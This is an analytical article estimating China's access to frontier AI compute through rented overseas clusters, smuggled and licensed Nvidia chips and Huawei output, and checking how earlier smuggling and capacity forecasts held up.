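ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters supply a third of the computing power usable for training the most advanced models. Training them requires thousands of chips in one place, and rented chips sit in much larger clusters than most Chinese-designed ones. If the 1.2 million H100e in rented clusters is a third, the usable total is 3.6 million. That includes all the rented clusters but only about half of the computing power inside China.

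In April ChinaTalk had argued nearly the opposite, that delays in sending data between China and foreign data centers would probably rule out large-scale training on rented chips. A reader objected that distance is not a barrier and that Chinese limits on sending user data abroad matter more. The reader is right about distance, because the chips in a training run mostly exchange data with each other within one site. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest models in Southeast Asia, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

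The smuggled share of this narrower total is harder to estimate. Epoch AI's 660,000 H100e would be 11% of ChinaTalk's 6 million and 18% of the 3.6 million, but the 18% assumes that all the smuggled chips are in large clusters. Many dealers sell a few dozen or a few hundred chips at a time. If only half of the smuggled computing power were in clusters big enough for frontier training, it would make up 9% of the narrower total, about a quarter of what renting supplies.

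## How are future diversion and capacity needs forecast, and how have forecasts fared?

The totals so far cover chips that had already reached China or that Chinese companies were already renting. Forecasts also require assumptions about what smugglers, buyers and governments will do. The oldest forecasts, made in 2023 for 2025, were far too low compared with later estimates.

### The 2023 forecasts

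Two think tank reports from October 2023 share an author, Erich Grunewald, and most of their analysis. In *AI chip smuggling into China*, Grunewald and Aird (2023) expected hundreds of restricted chips to reach China that year, with a 95% interval of 25 to 5,000. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), by Fist and Grunewald, summarized that work three weeks later and said the number could be in the low thousands. Epoch AI's estimates start in 2024, so there is no good later figure for 2023 to check these forecasts against.

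Grunewald and Aird asked how many chips smugglers could bring in during 2025 if they aimed for large quantities and the US took no new countermeasures. They simulated two routes. In one, shell companies in several countries place small orders with Nvidia's distributors. In the other, smugglers use cloud company fronts, a route Grunewald and Fist included again in their 2024 estimate.

| Forecast for 2025 | Median chips | 95% interval |
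|---|---|---|
| Shell companies | 1,500 | 10 to 190,000 |
| Cloud fronts | 14,000 | 900 to 210,000 |
| Overall judgment | 5,500 | 150 to 200,000 |

The overall figure is lower than the one for cloud fronts partly because Grunewald and Aird suspected that large-scale smuggling is harder than it looks. They put the chance that more than 25,000 chips would be smuggled in 2025 at about 20%.

Later estimates are well above that threshold. For 2024 alone, CNAS estimated around 140,000 chips and Epoch AI 169,000. For 2025, Epoch AI's median is 280,000, about 50 times the forecast, and the low end of its interval is 110,000. A lognormal distribution with the 2023 median and interval reproduces the 20% chance of exceeding 25,000, so it can be used to estimate how unlikely these outcomes seemed at the time. It gives a 5% chance of more than 110,000 chips and a less than 2% chance of more than 280,000.

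The later figures are also estimates, and both use Grunewald's vendor inputs. But the forecast looks too low even without those figures. Supermicro servers worth $510 million allegedly went to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. At Epoch AI's prices, they held about 16,000 chips, nearly three times the forecast for the whole year.

Grunewald and Aird were right about the smuggling method but wrong about the share of chips that smugglers would take. The alleged Supermicro scheme closely resembles the cloud fronts they described. Their forecast of world chip production also seems to have been about right. The top of their range for smuggled chips, 200,000, was about 4% of expected production, which implies 5 million chips in 2025. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make 5.9 million in 2026.

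Grunewald and Aird's calculation of smuggling costs suggests one reason. They estimated that cloud fronts would get only about 3% less computing power per dollar, assuming smugglers charged just enough to break even. They noted that smugglers might be able to charge far more, and Chinese buyers did pay 30% to 50% above US prices, which left smugglers a large profit.

Policy also changed. When Grunewald and Aird published, Nvidia could still sell its H800 to China. The US ended those sales later the same month, and Chinese companies that wanted fast Nvidia chips had to find them elsewhere.

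Fist and Grunewald thought smuggling should ideally stay at tens or hundreds of chips a year, because an AI developer needed thousands or tens of thousands to train a leading model. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval for 2025 would have been enough for several such developers.

### Grunewald's forecast for 2026

Grunewald's forecast covers every AI chip that China acquires in 2026, legally or not. It leaves out rented compute, because the Chinese users don't own the chips. The total is 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 150,000 to 600,000. Grunewald expected about 60% to be legally imported H200s and 25% to be Huawei chips made in China. The rest would be smuggled chips and Huawei chips made illegally abroad through front companies.

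At 2.5 H100e per B300, the total is 800,000 H100e, with an interval of 375,000 to 1.5 million. The next table shows each part as IT power, using the power per chip from the earlier sections and treating the whole remainder as smuggled Blackwells.

| Source | H100e | Chips | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s | 480,000 | 480,000 | 0.70 GW |
| Huawei chips made in China | 200,000 | 260,000 Ascend 910Cs | 0.42 GW |
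| Smuggled and foreign-made chips | 120,000 | 48,000 B300s | 0.10 GW |
| Total | 800,000 | | 1.2 GW |

The interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.3 GW. Converting the headline number as if China were buying 320,000 actual B300s would give only 0.67 GW, but H200s and Ascends need much more power for the same work. The Huawei line is also uncertain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026) estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia runs 123,000 H100e of Ascend 910Cs on 221 MW. That is 1.8 kW per H100e, which would lower the Huawei line to 0.36 GW.

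### Approved, shipped and delivered

The H200 was supposed to supply most of the total, and the US approved more than enough chips for that. On November 19, 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee published license data showing that BIS had approved 879,868 chips for China between December 2025 and May 2026, out of 3.4 million requested (Hindustan Times, *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China*, 2026). The approvals cover Nvidia's H200 and AMD's comparable MI325X. If each chip counts as one H100e, the approved chips come to nearly twice the legal imports in Grunewald's forecast and would need about 1.3 GW of IT power.

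Only a small fraction of the approved chips were delivered. In December 2025 Nvidia planned to send 40,000 to 80,000 H200s by mid-February, subject to Chinese approval, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025). By May 2026 none had arrived. In July Commerce Department official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress that shipments had begun but were "very few", Shepardson and Freifeld report for Reuters. Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 in August. By November several large internet companies had about 10,000 each, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If "several" means three to five, that is 30,000 to 50,000 chips, or 3% to 6% of the approvals.

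The delay came mostly from the Chinese side. China's government wants companies to buy domestic chips and has not approved large imports. CNA's sources say about 600,000 H200s are waiting in Hong Kong. The chips would need 0.87 GW of IT power, and Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* points out that Hong Kong can't power them.

The count of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia reported $2.4 billion of sales of licensed H200-generation products to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*. At $25,000 per chip, that is about 96,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $15 billion. Earlier sales can't explain much of the difference. Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, quotes Kessler's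 mid-July testimony that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the chips as sold, or the count is too high.

Whether the forecast failed on H200s depends partly on what counts as acquiring a chip. Chinese companies may already own some of the H200s in Hong Kong, but they can't use them there. Nvidia said on November 17 that it had stopped shipping licensed H200s to China, so any late surge would have to come from chips already in Hong Kong.

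### Was the total still right?

The rest of the forecast looks too low. Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei's 2026 output is 880,000 H100e, while Grunewald's figures for Huawei and for everything smuggled or made abroad total 320,000. Grunewald expected a shortage of high-bandwidth memory to hold Huawei back, but half of the chips in Epoch AI's estimate use a slower type. Smuggling may also have been much larger than forecast. SemiAnalysis attributes $11 billion of server trade largely to AI chips. That amount would buy 200,000 to 250,000 chips, or 500,000 to 625,000 H100e if they were Blackwells.

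| Source | Forecast for 2026, H100e | Later evidence, H100e |
|---|---|---|
| Legal H200s in mainland China | 480,000 | 30,000 to 50,000 |
| Huawei chips | 200,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled and foreign-made chips | 120,000 | 500,000 to 625,000 |
| Total | 800,000 | 1.4 to 1.6 million |

The later total is close to the top of Grunewald's 90% interval, so the forecast for the total held up better than the forecasts for individual channels. H200s fell far short, but Huawei and smugglers supplied more than expected. These errors partly offset each other because a shortfall in one channel tends to raise the others, as companies that can't import H200s have more reason to buy Ascends or pay smugglers. The comparison leaves out the more than 3 million weaker RTX Pro 5500 cards that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered from Nvidia, according to CNA.

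The power forecast was further off. If each Huawei chip needs 1.5 kW, as Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply, 1.5 million of them need 2.3 GW. Adding the smuggled chips and the few H200s brings the total to about 2.8 GW of IT power, more than twice the 1.2 GW forecast.

### Measuring a rule in months

ChinaTalk forecasts the effect of the November 2026 rule on rented compute in months of delay. A three-month delay means Chinese companies reach in June the computing power they would otherwise have had in March. ChinaTalk counts only installed chips in clusters of more than 2,000, including those rented abroad.

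The main result is that every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule actually stops will delay Chinese companies by slightly over a month by the end of 2028. The share that the rule stops is the most important unknown, and it explains about half of the spread in the model's results. It has three parts, which can be written as a simplified formula:

share stopped = share the rule covers × share of licenses denied × share that doesn't leak

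ChinaTalk assumes that the rule covers nearly all the rented clusters it can see. A broad reading of the exemption for recommender systems could shrink that share. License decisions are equally uncertain because BIS will review applications case by case and has not stated its criteria. Leakage occurs when a Chinese company keeps renting through an intermediary that hides the user's identity. The next table uses made-up values and a delay of 1.1 months per 10 points.

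| Example | Covered | Denied | Doesn't leak | Stopped | Delay by end of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 95% | 90% | 90% | 77% | 8.5 months |
| Moderate enforcement | 95% | 70% | 75% | 50% | 5.5 months |
| Broad exemption, many licenses | 60% | 50% | 70% | 21% | 2.3 months |

A hand calculation shows what else the result depends on. If computing power grows at a steady rate, losing a share of it costs the following amount of time:

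delay = doubling time × log₂(1 ÷ (1 − share lost))

ChinaTalk estimates that rented clusters supply a third of the computing power China can use for frontier training, so stopping 10% of them removes 3.3% of the total. If the total doubles every 12 months, the delay is 0.6 months. A delay of 1.1 months would require the total to double only about every 22 months, or the rented share to grow well beyond a third by 2028. The rule would delay China less if its other sources of chips grew faster.

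The delay applies to computing power. ChinaTalk expects a smaller gap in model quality, since Chinese developers can copy methods or train on the outputs of American models, so release dates are a poor test of the forecast. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) cites a source who expects Moonshot's major releases to go from about six months apart to more than a year apart if the company loses all overseas computing. It also reports that Zhipu's GLM-5.5, expected in November, is late. But American companies have also been blocking Chinese developers from training on their models' outputs, which could slow releases too. The rule's main effect on rented computing power also can't appear before the February 2027 license deadline for existing data centers.

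### Leasing abroad until 2029

SemiAnalysis made the best-known forecast of rented capacity before the new rule came out, but the two published accounts of it differ by a factor of two. ChinaTalk reports that China's largest cloud companies would double their overseas leasing to nearly 4 GW by 2029. ServerNews' *ByteDance заняла пятую часть мощностей дата-центров в КНР* reports that they already lease about 4 GW abroad and will double that, which would make about 8 GW.

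ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.2 million rented H100e provides a rough check. Supplying that much compute with Blackwells would take about 1.0 GW of IT power, or 1.3 GW for the whole facility at a peak PUE of 1.3. With H100s, it would take 1.7 GW, or 2.3 GW for the facility. Both facility totals are closer to 2 GW today than to 4 GW, so ChinaTalk's version looks more likely. The check isn't conclusive, because leases can include space that is still empty or that holds ordinary servers.

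Long contracts support this forecast, but they can be cancelled. The Carnegie Endowment reported in May 2026 that Chinese customers had reserved much of the new capacity in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand for five to seven years. In early November, however, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent after US officials raised concerns, according to ChinaTalk. A Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times quotes Daniel Nishball, SemiAnalysis' research director, as saying the new rule will "close the door to most Chinese lab remote access". If he is right, the forecast doubling will not happen.

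### Buyers switch channels

Forecasts for a single channel can easily fail because buyers can switch to another. The Wall Street Journal's sources say Chinese companies are already looking for data centers in the US and Europe that they can use through local firms without obvious ties to China. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* names Japan and Kazakhstan as other possible locations, and suggests China could gradually let in the H200s in Hong Kong.

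That last option could cancel much of the rule's effect. If the rule stops half of the 1.2 million rented H100e, Chinese companies lose 600,000 H100e, the same amount as the reported stock in Hong Kong. A decision in Beijing could then replace the lost computing power almost one for one, and the delay of five or six months in the middle example would mostly disappear. The replacement would come with a different need for data centers in China:

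| Replacement for 600,000 rented H100e | Chips | IT power needed in China |
|---|---|---|
| Rented Blackwells in other countries | 240,000 | none |
| Smuggled Blackwells | 240,000 | 0.50 GW |
| H200s from Hong Kong | 600,000 | 0.87 GW |
| Ascend 910Cs | 790,000 | 1.3 GW |
| Ascend 950DTs | 1.2 million | 2.2 GW |

Switching also makes smuggling harder to measure. CNA reports that small quantities of H200s have entered mainland China through intermediaries, and that an eight-chip H200 server there cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. Some of those servers may hold chips that the US licensed for export but China did not admit. Reporters who count H200s for sale in Shenzhen can no longer assume that all of them evaded US controls, as was possible for the 2024 resale estimates.

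### Efficiency changes the megawatts

Converting a forecast in gigawatts into computing power also requires an assumption about chip efficiency. On Epoch AI's trend, AI chips become 1.26 times as efficient each year, so computing power per watt doubles in three years. If the nearly 4 GW of leased capacity in 2029 means facility power, it would support about 3.7 million H100e with current Blackwells and 7.4 million with chips that follow the trend. A data center filled in 2026 keeps its 2026 efficiency unless the operator replaces the chips, so the real figure would probably fall between the two.

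The trend may not apply inside China, where the available chips depend on the controls. Huawei's 950DT needs more power per H100e than the older 910C. According to a July 2026 Goldman Sachs report cited in UDN's *陸資料中心容量世界第二 字節占比超過20%成最大租戶*, Chinese chips deliver 10% to 30% as much computing power per watt as imported ones. At those ratios, replacing 1 GW of imported chips would take 3.3 to 10 GW. By Epoch AI's figures, replacing 1 GW of Blackwells with 910Cs would take about 2.5 GW. UBS expects domestic manufacturers to supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025, according to Hindustan Times. In that case, China could need much more capacity even if its total computing power grows slowly.

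Forecasts of data center construction leave open how much computing power the buildings will hold. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, count just over 24 GW of data centers of all kinds in China and note that published estimates differ by a factor of 15. Rystad Energy's *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030* (2026) projects 40 GW by the end of 2026, with 39% of it for AI and scientific computing, and more than 60 GW by 2030, with 48%. Those figures imply about 13 GW of additional AI capacity in four years, roughly half of what UBS's Ken Liu expects by 2029. Goldman Sachs found that customers were filling new Chinese data centers more slowly than expected, partly because chips were scarce, so many planned buildings could stand partly empty for years.
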